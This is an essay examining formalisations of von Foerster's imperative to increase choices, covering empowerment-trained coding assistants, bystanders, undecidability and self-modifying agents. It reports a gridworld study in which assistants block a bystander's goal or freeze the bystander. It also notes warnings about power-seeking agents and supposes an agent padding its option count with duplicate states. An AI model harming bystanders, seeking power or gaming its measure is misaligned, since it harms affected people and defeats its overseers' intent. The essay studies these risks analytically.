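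Their method takes a finished program, cuts it off at a random point, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the rest of the text is. It then trains the assistant on the longest stretch of that text whose probability stays above a threshold. The programs were another model's attempts at 4,138 competition problems, so the training needed no feedback from people. In simulations where a language model stood in for the programmer, the method raised the share of problems solved by an average of 192% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

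Ellis and colleagues also had 18 people use two assistants without knowing which was which. One had been trained this way, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per suggestion.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
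| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

People liked an assistant that made fewer and shorter suggestions, but it is less clear whether it gave them more options. The human study can't separate the effect of empowerment from that of brevity, though in the simulations the method beat an assistant limited to ten tokens. Predictability is also a one-sided test of influence, because writing nearly certain text can't have much influence, but writing unpredictable text may not have much either. For example, whether a programmer calls a variable "n" or "count" is hard to predict but makes no difference to what the program does. Even so, von Foerster might have approved of the division of labour, in which the machine fills in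 what the context already settles and the person decides the rest.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) apply the same kind of measure to the machine itself in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They measure how strongly a language-model agent's actions affect what happens next, and propose this as an indicator of its capability. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to increase its own empowerment, instead of its user's, would create a general power-seeking agent.

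### Bystanders

An assistant that serves one person may still affect others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal that moved to another cell when reached. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment three steps ahead or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and neither objective included the bystander.

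Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random:

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
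| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The harm took several forms. In one layout, the assistant could only push boxes. It moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, an assistant used boxes to make a narrow gap and stood in it, much like blocking the only doorway between two rooms.

The 96% comes from assistants that inferred the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowering assistant had less reason to do this because it calculated the user's future as if the bystander would move at random. This assumption was false, since the bystander was walking towards a goal, but it protected the bystander without the assistant having any concern for their options.

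The figures also depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared there, so the assistant left the box alone. A random assistant might have moved it by accident, so leaving it counts as disempowering the bystander. If the comparison were with an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost no options. People disagree about whether failing to free someone is as bad as locking them in, and anyone who measures lost options takes a side by choosing a baseline.

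Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Because empowerment is measured in bits, this resembles the sum of logarithms that favoured policy Q. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward, which came from reaching goals. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally, but they point out that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. A user who paid for the assistant might well want a different weighting than the bystander would.

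## Options that cannot be listed in advance

Whoever's options an agent counts, it can count only the ones that its model describes. Nadin, in *Foresight AND Hindsight*, his 2020 commentary on the FSX article, takes this to be fatal. His argument is brief, and its steps are roughly these:

1. Living things are "G-complex", so every model of them is partial.
2. If people should act so as to increase their choices, then both the space of choices and the time in which people make them are open-ended.
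3. Nobody can therefore describe all the choices, because they keep multiplying, and the descriptions will not be consistent.
4. Algorithmic computation is decidable by definition.
5. So nobody has proved that FSX corresponds to the imperative, and nobody could.

The G evidently stands for Gödel. Nadin sets a threshold of decidability. One model or a finite number of models captures how a system below the threshold changes, but no model is complete for systems above it, where he places all living things.

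A partial model can still be good enough. An omission matters to an FSX agent only if it changes which action ranks highest, so a model of a billiard table can leave out the colour of the cloth. Undecidability isn't limited to living things. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on an endless grid switch on and off by a rule that fits in two sentences, yet the grid can run any computer program, and Gödel's and Turing's limits apply to it in full.

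The claim about open-endedness seems right, provided "open-ended" means more than "endless", since the whole numbers never end and yet one short rule describes them all. Options do exclude one another, since a traveller can't take both the train and the car, but a description that lists them as alternatives is still consistent. If Nadin has Gödel's theorem in mind, it shows that a system of the relevant kind is incomplete *or* inconsistent, so a modeller who accepts gaps can avoid contradictions.

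Nadin says that no proof of the correspondence exists "because it cannot be produced". That may be true, but the same would be true of any formal version of an informal rule. Computer scientists are confident that Turing's machines can carry out every step-by-step method, and they have a great deal of evidence but no formal proof. The missing proof is at most a reason to prefer a weaker phrase, like the "computational overlap" of *Control and Behavior*.

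### What no program can count

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop, so the claim that algorithmic computation is decidable by definition is false. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that reads another program's text, uses the algorithm to find out whether that program would stop if it read its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, this new program would stop if and only if it didn't, so the algorithm cannot exist.

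Nadin may mean "deterministic", a word he also uses for these machines. Each step of an ordinary program follows from the one before, but that does not provide a general method for working out what the program will eventually do.

This "halting problem" limits FSX. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a yard with two squares. The other leads to a hall with a single square, where a computer with unlimited memory starts running a program *P*. If *P* ever stops, a gate opens from the hall into a garden with three more squares. An agent that counts every square it could ever reach gets two for the yard. For the hall, it gets four if *P* stops and one if *P* runs for ever, so it should choose the hall if and only if *P* stops. An algorithm that chose correctly for every *P* would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

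In a world that can run any program, no algorithm can always tell whether a given state is reachable, and the exact number of reachable states is uncomputable if the horizon has no limit. Particular cases may be easy or very hard. For example, *P* might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stop when it finds one. The agent would then have to settle the conjecture before picking a door. It could run *P* for a while, but as long as the gate stayed shut, it couldn't tell whether its count would go up later.

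A finite horizon removes the problem, because an agent that looks a thousand steps ahead only has to run *P* for a thousand steps and check the gate. A finite model also removes it, even without a horizon, because the set of reachable states in a model with *N* states stops growing after at most *N* − 1 steps. All the FSX programs in the 2020 article and its successors look a limited distance ahead, so Turing's result doesn't apply to them. But the result does mean that a modeller can't always avoid choosing an arbitrary horizon by letting the agent look ahead for ever.

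The choice of door is still not undecidable in von Foerster's sense, in which no framework fixes the answer. Whether *P* stops depends on *P* alone, so nobody is free to decide that it does. Turing showed that following rules doesn't always lead to an answer, but that doesn't show that there is something to choose.

### The toolmaker

Nadin's objection is better made without a theorem. An agent can count only the options its model describes, so it has no reason to look for options the model leaves out.

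A toolmaker can spend a free afternoon forging a hammer or tinkering with scrap metal. Her model lists four uses for the hammer and two results of tinkering, a useless lump or unchanged scrap. An FSX agent in her place forges the hammer because four is more than two. Suppose tinkering would have produced the first screwdriver, which people could have used to turn screws, open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape off putty. The agent didn't count these uses because they weren't in the model. If it sells the hammer, the counts are the same the next day, so it forges another.

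If the agent found a screwdriver by accident, it would list the tool's uses and value it enough to take good care of it. But it still couldn't value the act of inventing. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because a longer horizon only adds combinations of things already on the list.

Most of those uses come from *The World Is Not a Theorem* by Kauffman and Roli (2021), who also suggest tying the screwdriver to a stick, spearing fish with it and renting out the spear for 5% of the catch. They argue that the number of uses is indefinite, meaning that it is neither a particular finite number nor known to be infinite. The uses have no natural order, and nobody can deduce one from another. For example, knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell anyone that its corners can crack coconuts. Uses also depend on what else exists, so nobody in 1265 could have used a screwdriver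 to short-circuit an electrical connection.

### Endless and open-ended

The argument began in biology, with Longo, Montévil and Kauffman's *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012). Their example is lungfish that got water in their lungs. A sac containing both air and water could evolve into a swim bladder, which keeps a fish from rising or sinking. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live in them. Natural selection favoured the bladder because it helped the fish, not because worms could live in it. Longo and colleagues call this relation "enablement", since the bladder makes the worm's way of life possible without causing it. They say nobody could list every new function that parts of the human body might acquire over the next three million years, or know when the list was complete.

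They contrast this with physics, where the space of possibilities is often infinite but has a finite description, because the same rules hold throughout it. Physicists can even allow for an unknown number of particles, since a new electron has the same properties as the old ones. Nadin's argument depends on this contrast, because an FSX agent could manage well on an endless board, where every new cell is like the last, but fails when a new *kind* of thing appears.

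Kauffman and Roli go further and claim that set theory doesn't apply to uses at all, so uses cannot be counted. One of their reasons is that two sets are identical only if they have the same members, and nobody can prove once and for all which uses a screwdriver or an engine block has. But this axiom defines when sets are identical, whether or not anyone can prove that they are. The uses people have found for screwdrivers so far form a set, and someone could roughly count them, though nobody has a list of the uses people will find over the next thousand years.

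One reply is to describe the world so finely that nothing in it can be new. Every future tool is some arrangement of atoms, so a model that lists all the arrangements already includes it. Kauffman and Roli answer that nobody could tell from such a description which features will matter. An FSX agent would have exactly this trouble. It would count every misshapen lump as a state equal to the screwdriver, so a granularity fine enough to include all inventions is too fine to favour any of them. The list would also be hopelessly long. There are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins of 200 amino acids. If every particle in the universe made a different one in each of the shortest intervals that physics recognises, making them all would take 10¹²⁰ times the age of the universe. (Kauffman and Roli put it at 10³⁷ times, but the figures they start from give the larger number.)

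It is much less clear that any of this separates people from machines. Kauffman and Roli conclude that an animal's brain can't be equivalent to a disembodied computer, and *Naturalizing relevance realization* argues that no algorithm can completely capture how living things pick out what is relevant to them. But the toolmaker can't list all the future uses of a screwdriver either. If she can follow von Foerster's rule without a complete list, the lack of one doesn't stop a program from following it. The difference would have to be that she can add to her list when she comes across something new, and a program can't.

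### Growing awareness

Economists have worked out how a person might revise their beliefs when the list grows. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) starts with a list of acts and a list of consequences, and builds scenarios that each assign one consequence to every act. (Karni and Vierø call these scenarios states, but they are not states in the FSX sense.) With *m* consequences and *n* acts there are *m*ⁿ scenarios. The toolmaker has two acts, forging and tinkering. If each can produce either a familiar tool or a lump, there are 2² = 4 scenarios. If she discovers a third possible consequence, a tool of a new kind, there are 3² = 9. If she discovers a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8, because each old scenario splits in two according to what the new act would produce.

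In ordinary Bayesian updating, new information only rules scenarios out, and those that remain keep their relative probabilities. Karni and Vierø prove that a person whose preferences meet certain axioms also keeps these ratios when scenarios are added. Suppose the toolmaker assigned probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to her four scenarios. If she now assigns a total of 20% to the five new ones, the old ones fall to 32%, 24%, 16% and 8%. The theorem doesn't determine the total for the new scenarios. It also depends on an axiom that a discovery doesn't change her preferences regarding the old scenarios, which isn't always true. Karni, with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), later allowed for discoveries that show an old scenario to be impossible.

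This shows that an agent's model can grow without the agent starting over. However, until she makes a discovery, the toolmaker in this theory acts as if her list were complete, so she still has no reason to tinker.

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add a consequence called "none of the above", with its own probability and utility. The utility is high for people who find the unknown exciting and low for people who fear it. One of their examples is a choice between an established medicine and a new one that is more likely to have unforeseen effects. The probability of "none of the above" can fall after a discovery, as when explorers filled in the map of the Earth, or rise, as when the discovery of DNA's structure led to a whole field of further questions.

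An FSX agent could keep a similar reserve. If tinkering has a probability *p* of producing something unlisted, and that thing would have *w* uses, the expected count for tinkering is 2 + *pw*. The agent prefers tinkering to the hammer if *pw* is greater than 2. With *p* at 10%, the unlisted thing would need more than twenty uses.

We can estimate *p* without a full list of outcomes, despite Kauffman and Roli's objection that there can be no probabilities without one. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If the toolmaker has tinkered on fifty afternoons and five kinds of result came up exactly once, the chance of something new next time is about 10%. She must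 assume that future afternoons will be like past ones. The method does not estimate *w*, which she can only guess from how useful earlier inventions turned out to be.

The reserve also does not cover new acts, because "none of the above" includes only unforeseen consequences of acts already on the list. Karni and Vierø leave anticipating new acts to future work. This gap matters for the imperative because new things to do are surely a large part of what von Foerster wanted to increase.

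### Rewarding novelty

A programmer could avoid these estimates by rewarding the agent for anything new. That would encourage the toolmaker to move beyond hammers, but it would also reward her for listing hammers forged on a Tuesday as a separate item in her catalogue. Splitting an old state in two raises the count of states as much as gaining a new one, and it is usually much easier.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, propose a test that mere relabelling fails. A new concept has to pay for itself over a whole family of tasks, and it has to bring at least one task within reach that was out of reach before. Let *L*(*f*) be the length of the shortest solution to task *f* that the agent can find with its old concepts, *L′*(*f*) the length with the new one added, and *c* the length of the new concept's definition. The concept pays for itself if

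*c* + Σ *L′*(*f*) < Σ *L*(*f*)

Say the toolmaker has nine jobs that take 9 steps each to describe, 81 in all, and a tenth that takes 14, and she never finds solutions longer than 10 steps. Defining a screwdriver takes 12 steps. With it, each of the nine jobs takes 4, so the total falls to 12 + 36 = 48, and the tenth job takes 7, which she can now find. Defining a Tuesday hammer takes 2 steps and shortens nothing, so the total rises to 83. (The sum here covers only jobs that were feasible already. Cao and Yang sum over all the tasks and give an infeasible one infinite length, so a concept that made every task feasible would pass however long its definition was.)

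Someone has to supply the tasks, and nobody in 1265 would have listed a job that involved electricity. Part of a new concept's value lies in tasks that nobody can state until the concept exists, a problem Cao and Yang call the verifier gap. They suggest keeping a population of explorers that hold on to apparently useless ideas long enough to find out whether they have a use. This is sensible, and roughly how science works, but an agent that can't keep every idea still needs a way to choose which to keep.

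Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, argue that an agent can keep producing things that are new and learnable without getting better at anything. They therefore measure how much information about its environment an agent needs to earn a given average reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising that amount in proportion to time.

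No finite list of actions meets this standard. With eight actions, an agent never needs more than 3 bits to pick the right one, however long it learns. An infinite list may not meet it either. If the actions' values are unrelated, the agent needs at most log₂ *T* bits after *T* tries, which is about 10 bits after a thousand tries and only about 20 after a million.

The paper's example of an environment that does qualify is in effect an endless row of switches. Each switch adds an unknown amount to the reward while it is on. These amounts follow a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of the switches are worth turning on, and the agent sees only a noisy total. An agent that tries to handle the whole row at once turns on far too many bad switches, and its losses have no limit. An agent that considers only the first *M* switches never uses more than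 *M* bits. An agent that starts with a few switches and adds more at the right pace can keep improving forever.

This proves that a program can keep enlarging the set of options it considers, and keep gaining by it. But the switches are all of one kind, and Zhu and Van Roy describe the entire row in a line or two. The row is endless, like physics, but lacks the open-endedness of tools. The designer also has to set the pace of widening, which Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge as a limitation, and their method needs a reward to tell useful novelty from useless.

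### Programs that make their own tools

Some recent programs invent new kinds of action. Live-SWE-agent, described in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), repairs software and starts with little more than a command line. As it works, it writes tools for editing and searching code, then uses and improves them, mostly within the same repair. For the agent in *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026), requesting a new tool is one of the listed actions at every step, alongside using an existing one, and the agent keeps the tools it makes.

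An agent's model can also grow. The learning agent in the 2020 article learned how the cells of its grid were connected but could not add a new kind of state. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) presents an agent that experiments on its surroundings, discovers hidden conditions under which causes have different effects, and adds those conditions to its model.

Relabelling also happens in practice. According to *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (2026), Live-SWE-agent's tools form clusters of tools that do the same job. To avoid this, Yunjue Agent, which starts with no tools and makes its own, merges duplicates. Adding tools can cause problems even when they do different jobs. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) points out that a growing library gives the program more irrelevant descriptions to read and more tools to choose from,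 although a recurring task usually needs only a few.

Such programs could invent something new even though every tool they might write is a string of characters, and all the strings could in principle be listed in advance. Every book that a person might write is also a string of characters. Kauffman and Roli themselves bring up Borges's story of a library that contains every possible 410-page book, to show that the letters alone don't distinguish a book from gibberish. If people can still write something new despite that library, a list of possible programs doesn't prevent a program from doing so.

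*A Matter of Time* (2026) sets a higher standard. An agent that only adapts chooses from a fixed repertoire, whereas living things also acquire new sensors, new ways of acting and new codes, and stay organised while they do so. Software seems to meet at least part of this standard, since a tool that reads a new type of file is effectively a new sensor.

Programs can also change how they modify themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite would raise its expected utility. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version was feasible until language models became capable enough, and the Darwin Gödel Machine then replaced the proof with practical tests. That machine improves its own coding ability, which also makes it better at rewriting itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that getting better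 at poetry would not have the same effect, so the agents it describes, called hyperagents, can also edit the rewriting procedure.

In July 2026, Cao and Yang still placed no system on the top rung of their ladder of autonomy, where an agent would revise both its concepts and its standards by itself. They placed DreamCoder one rung below. This program saves recurring fragments of its solutions as new commands and uses them to solve later problems, but people still give it the problems and the standard of success.

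These programs make tools to complete tasks people gave them, not to maximise their options, and they can use the tasks to judge which tools are worth keeping. An FSX agent on the ten-by-ten board, with the same freedom to rewrite itself, could raise its count more easily by replacing each cell on its list with a thousand numbered duplicates. This would take about one line of code and give it nowhere new to go. If the agent judged changes by its old list, neither the duplicates nor a real invention would raise the count. Both would raise it under the new list, and the duplicates would take less work. To distinguish duplicates from inventions, the agent needs some idea of what its options are for.

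## Whether following a computed rule is still choosing

Even if a programmer solved all these problems and gave an FSX agent a complete list of options and a good way to measure them, the agent might still not be choosing anything. Von Foerster held that people can decide only undecidable questions, because a framework has already settled the others, and FSX is such a framework.

### The argument from undecidable questions

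The agent on square 2 of the corridor steps right because its own square has a two-step count of 4 and the next has 5. The list of squares, the rules of movement and the horizon determined this step before the agent counted anything. By von Foerster's standard, the agent doesn't decide to step right, just as a pupil doesn't decide that 3,396,714 is even. A bigger tree wouldn't make the step a decision, because he considered very hard questions decidable too.

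Ties between actions don't give the program a choice either, because it breaks them by another fixed rule or by a random number. In Paris, von Foerster distinguished choice from randomness, saying that the complement of necessity is choice, not chance.

An agent that learns is a slightly harder case. Von Foerster used the term "trivial machine" for anything that always gives the same output for the same input. Sweeting quotes his complaint that schools are "trivialization institutes", which teach a child to answer "six" instead of "green" when asked for two times three. An FSX agent is trivial in this sense if its model and its way of breaking ties are fixed. If it learns its model, it is no longer trivial, because its moves depend on its past and may surprise an observer. But a learning rule determines how the past affects the moves, so the agent still doesn't decide anything.

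Von Foerster himself made the argument less clear. His 1995 booklet of maxims lists the halting problem among the questions that are undecidable in principle, alongside whether I am part of the universe or apart from it. But nobody is free to decide whether a program stops, so the argument depends on his broader sense of "undecidable".

The argument has to be about the criteria by which someone answers a question, not the physical process that produces the answer. If computing ruled out deciding, no person would ever have decided anything, because a brain presumably obeys physical laws, and von Foerster said that it computes colours, sounds and a stable reality. Someone wondering whether to leave home may have no criterion that settles the matter, whatever their neurons are doing, whereas an FSX agent always has one, except when options tie.

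The argument is about following rules, and applies to machines only because they follow them. Von Foerster's postulate restricts which questions anyone can decide, and leaves open who or what could decide them. Sweeting notes that people sometimes turn it into "only we can decide the undecidable", which sounds as though it excludes machines, but that version is not in the Paris address. Nadin, however, denies that any of the computational processes in the 2020 article has agency.

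A person could do the same count with pencil and paper and resolve to obey it, but they could also stop. In Paris, von Foerster quoted the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who called each human being the novelist of himself, able to be an original writer or a plagiarist but not to escape choosing. Someone who lives by FSX is a plagiarist in this sense, but they still have to decide whether to keep obeying the count, a choice they cannot make by counting. For a person, then, following a computed rule is still choosing, though perhaps only in this limited way. The agent in the corridor can only step left, step right or stay put, and none of these actions gives up the rule.

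### The designer's decisions

If the agent decides nothing, someone else must have decided how far it looks ahead and what it counts. Sweeting offers a useful comparison with professional codes of conduct. A professional who works under a code is responsible for conforming to it but not for its content. The people who write or revise the code have to decide whom it covers and which values come first, and they have no framework that settles these questions. An FSX agent is like the professional, except that it can't leave the role, and its designer is like the people who write the code.

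This matters most when the designer's decisions are no longer visible. Suppose a council has to close one of two bus routes, and an official counts the places that passengers can reach on each. Within half an hour, they can reach 40 places on route 1 and 25 on route 2; within an hour, they can reach 55 and 70. The official sets the limit at half an hour and tells the passengers of route 2 that the figures left the council no alternative. This is very close to what von Foerster complained of in politicians, and it is more convincing than the usual excuse because the arithmetic is correct.

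Sweeting thinks von Foerster divides responsibility too sharply, as if people were responsible only for undecidable questions. Someone answering a decidable question is still responsible for getting it right, and for deciding whether to answer it at all. On this view, the official can't blame the limit solely on whoever wrote the software, because anyone who could have refused to use the figures, or asked for others, shares the responsibility.

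### Ethics that stays implicit

Von Foerster's other premise, taken from Wittgenstein, is that nobody can articulate ethics. In Paris he also read out Wittgenstein's next remark in the *Tractatus*, which helps to explain this premise. When someone lays down a law of the form "Thou shalt", one's first thought is "And what if I do not do it?" The usual answer is a punishment, but Wittgenstein held that ethics has nothing to do with punishment and reward in the ordinary sense, and that any ethical reward must lie in the action itself. Von Foerster concluded that he should let language and action ride on an "underground river of ethics" without ever making the ethics explicit.

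FSX partly meets this, since the agent can act without any external reward. But it values an action for the states that could follow, whereas Wittgenstein placed the value in the action itself. The objective is also explicit, because a programmer has to write it down before the agent can act.

A programmer could hide the objective. Charlesworth and Turner's neural network steers agents much as the counting rule does, without counting anything. If "implicit" meant only that nobody could find the rule written inside the agent, this network would qualify, and so would a network trained to imitate a thief.

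Whether any explicit objective could be acceptable depends on why ethics has to stay implicit. If no statement can express ethics, then neither a formula nor "Act always so as to increase the number of choices" can. If the trouble is moralising, a formula is harmless as long as people apply it only to themselves. For example, "I take the action that leaves me the most reachable states" is not a command to anyone. FSX programs don't meet even this milder condition well, because programmers usually write them as instructions for something else to carry out.

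Von Foerster's own statement of the imperative fails the stricter test. In Paris, he introduced Ethics as a woman whose sisters allow her to remain unseen, and then had her say the rule out loud and repeat it for emphasis. The first-person version in his booklet still stands under the heading "The Ethical Imperative!", and most readers will take it as advice. He can hardly have missed this, having opened the address by saying that it is impossible to talk about ethics. (Wittgenstein was in similar difficulty, and told readers of the *Tractatus* to throw its propositions away once they had understood them.)

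The booklet also contains a maxim that helps defend a computational reading of the imperative: "The hearer, not the speaker determines the meaning of an utterance." If von Foerster was right about that, nobody can dismiss such a reading just because he would have disliked it. But it would also mean that Hornischer and his co-authors chose to read the sentence as corresponding to FSX, rather than discovering the correspondence in it, and by von Foerster's principles they are responsible for that choice.

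### Dialogue and overlap

In the Paris address, von Foerster gave Ethics two sisters, Metaphysics and Dialogics. Dialogics works through language, which he compared to a dance: "It takes two to language." In a monologue, a speaker uses words to point at things, but in a dialogue, the speaker uses them to invite another person to join in. He thought Descartes, who published his insight for others to read, should have concluded "I think, therefore we are".

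Dodig-Crnkovic argues in her commentary that FSX leaves out dialogue. She calls the maximisation of future states a "metaphysical mechanism" and says that people also need dialogue to negotiate shared values and work out which of the many options are good. Her example is Covid-19, which was at its height when she wrote. Computational models helped people understand what might happen, but people also had to examine the values of the possible futures.

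Formalisers who tried to measure options kept facing the question of who decides which ones are worth having, and her proposal answers it. In the paint-shop example, suppose the people concerned agree that a shade is worth half as much as a place. Action A gives access to two places and three shades, so it is worth 3.5 places, while action B, with four places and one shade, is worth 4.5. If a painter joins the conversation and persuades the others that a shade is worth two places, A is worth 8 and B is worth 6. A program can use either set of values but can't derive them by counting. The conversation must continue after the program runs, because people may change their minds when they see what it does. The conversation can also go wrong, most obviously when the people affected are absent, like the bystander whose goal the assistant blocked.

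Only the word "metaphysical" seems wrong, since von Foerster reserved it for deciding undecidable questions, which the people in the conversation do and FSX does not.

In *Control and Behavior*, Rovenskaya and Strelkovskii propose a "computational overlap" between the imperative and FSX, which requires only that the two sometimes recommend the same action. This is a weaker claim than an interpretation, which would have to account for the person who decides because it claims to give the meaning of the imperative. Someone in the corridor might move to the middle because they care about keeping their options open, and an FSX agent would make the same move because 5 is greater than 4. The argument from undecidable questions doesn't count against an overlap of this kind.

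They also connect both ideas with robust control, the engineering of controllers that keep working under any disturbance within stated limits, such as an autopilot that holds its course in any wind up to a certain speed. The connection is natural because keeping options open is a common way to prepare for the unknown, but FSX has no target like the autopilot's course.

One could combine the two by choosing the action with the highest worst-case count. Suppose a mountain road has ten exits in dry weather and none in a flood, while a valley road has four in either case. An FSX agent that assumes dry weather takes the mountain road, while a robust version takes the valley road because it has more exits in a flood. The robust version is more cautious, but someone still has to decide how bad a flood to allow for.

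In their reply to the commentaries, Hornischer and colleagues write that they needed to clarify some definitions because the commentators had projected FSX onto many different systems. They also discuss FSX's "compatibility" with the imperative, which is a much lower standard than the almost literal correspondence in the original article. Keeping a diary, for example, is compatible with von Foerster's rule without being an interpretation of it. Clearer definitions may well answer the complaint that "FSX" covers too many different methods, but they can't answer the argument from undecidable questions, because a more exactly defined procedure leaves less to decide.

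### Sweeting's rereading

Sweeting suggests changing the imperative so that "choices" means acts of choosing instead of things to choose between. The rule is then to act so that there are more decisions to make. People can do this by reopening frameworks they had treated as settled, which he calls "undeciding the decidable".

His main example is the sum of the angles in a triangle. The familiar answer, 180 degrees, depends on Euclid's parallel postulate. People usually assume the postulate without mentioning it, so the question seems to leave nothing to decide. Other geometries give different answers. On a globe, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. Someone who learns this may well go back to Euclid for everyday purposes, but they have now decided to use the geometry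 that gives 180 degrees.

The two readings of the imperative lead to different conclusions here. This person uses the same geometry as before but has made a new decision. Conversely, when a supermarket increases its range of toothpastes from 20 to 40, shoppers have twice as many options but still make one decision.

Practical frameworks can be reopened by breaking them in public, as the police in Montreal found.

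During a long dispute over pensions, officers who had no right to strike went to work in brightly coloured trousers instead of their uniform trousers. The dress code still applied, but they had made obeying it a choice.

Sweeting prefers his reading partly because the earth is finite and unequal. He thinks that giving people more alternatives is a good defence against paternalism but not an all-purpose principle, because it matters whose possibilities increase, whose do not, and what resources the new possibilities use. Suppose a pump lets an upstream farm grow six more kinds of crop, but leaves two downstream farms with too little water, so each can grow two fewer kinds. The total number of options rises by two. On Sweeting's reading, the farmers should instead ask who divided up the water, and treat the division as something they can change.

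That is a better question, but asking it may not help the farms downstream. If they have a settled right to some of the water, reopening the matter puts it at risk, and the upstream farm may be the stronger negotiator. Sweeting accepts that many frameworks have good reasons behind them, but "increase the number of decisions" doesn't distinguish these from the bad ones. Some settled questions are better left alone, as with Velleman's duellist, who was safer when he didn't have to decide whether to accept a challenge.

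### Counting the open assumptions

Sweeting doesn't offer a formula, but a formaliser could try defining *R* as the number of assumptions behind an agent's behaviour that are open to revision. For the agent in the corridor, the list of assumptions might contain the five things a formaliser has to supply: the options, the measure, the world model with its horizon, the decision rule and the beneficiary. An ordinary FSX program has *R* = 0. If the agent can revise only its measure, *R* = 1, and the maximum is 5.

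*R* depends on how someone words the list of assumptions, so it has the same problem as counting options. The world model and the horizon could count as two assumptions, which would raise the maximum to 6. Euclid's five postulates could be written as one long postulate without changing the geometry.

An agent that maximises *R* would also leave every assumption unsettled. The designer Ranulph Glanville recommended something similar for von Foerster's question of whether one is part of the universe or apart from it. Sweeting quotes Glanville's wish to be a "guardian of the undecidable question" and sit on the fence. That may be wise for one metaphysical question, but an agent that did it with everything would, like the traveller who never uses the five-city ticket, collect decisions without making any.

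A regress starts when the programmer specifies how the agent should revise an assumption. Suppose one rule, *r*₀, picks the move and a second, *r*₁, picks the horizon that *r*₀ uses. If *r*₁ selects whichever horizon gives the higher count, there is never a reason to select a shorter one, because looking further ahead can't reduce the number of reachable squares. The designer therefore has to supply another standard. But then *r*₁ fixes the horizon just as the designer used to, so the horizon isn't really open to revision. Changing that requires *r*₁ to be open to revision too, which requires an *r*₂, and so on. However many levels there are, the top rule and the agent's observations together determine everything below, and without a top rule the agent never moves.

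According to Dodig-Crnkovic, von Foerster described biological computers as having programs, metaprograms and meta-metaprograms. But he didn't think one had to keep adding levels. When Yveline Rey asked after the Paris address whether she could go on to third-order cybernetics, he said that she could but that it would add nothing new, because at the second order one already steps into "the circle that closes upon itself". For example, someone who asks what purpose the notion of purpose serves is already applying the notion to itself.

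The equivalent in software is a rule that can revise every rule, including itself, and some self-modifying programs come close to this. Because the rule can revise itself, it doesn't need an endless series of higher rules to revise it. But the program's original text, its later observations and any random numbers it uses still determine each revision, so von Foerster's postulate still applies.

People can't question frameworks for ever either. Sweeting says that nobody in a practical situation can step back as far as they might want, and that his rule is no excuse for delay. Someone who leaves a framework unquestioned for now has made an undecidable decision, because they could always have gone further. Gaining Systemic Insight's *On Decisions* (2021) points to a similar idea in the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who apparently held that only something undecidable can be a real decision, and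 who took from Kierkegaard the view that the moment of decision is finite and urgent. A program can stop after a number of steps chosen by its designer. A person may also run out of time, but usually nobody has specified in advance which assumption they should stop at.

### What the formaliser can reply

A formaliser can accept nearly all of this and still defend the work more modestly, as a simplified model. Scientists routinely study such models without mistaking them for the thing itself. *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method* (2018) argues that philosophers have made more progress this way than they realise, and cites Rudolf Carnap's formal work on meaning as an example. There is also a precedent in von Foerster's own laboratory. Dodig-Crnkovic recalls that Ricardo Uribe wrote the first programs there to visualise autopoiesis, the process by which living systems produce and maintain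 themselves. Uribe knew that such systems need bodies, but people could learn from the programs without believing they were alive.

An FSX model can clarify the imperative in the same way, without serving as anyone's ethics, by bringing out points that are easy to miss in von Foerster's sentence. The corridor shows that "always increase" cannot be obeyed in the middle, and the two rooms show that having many possible outcomes is different from having control over them.

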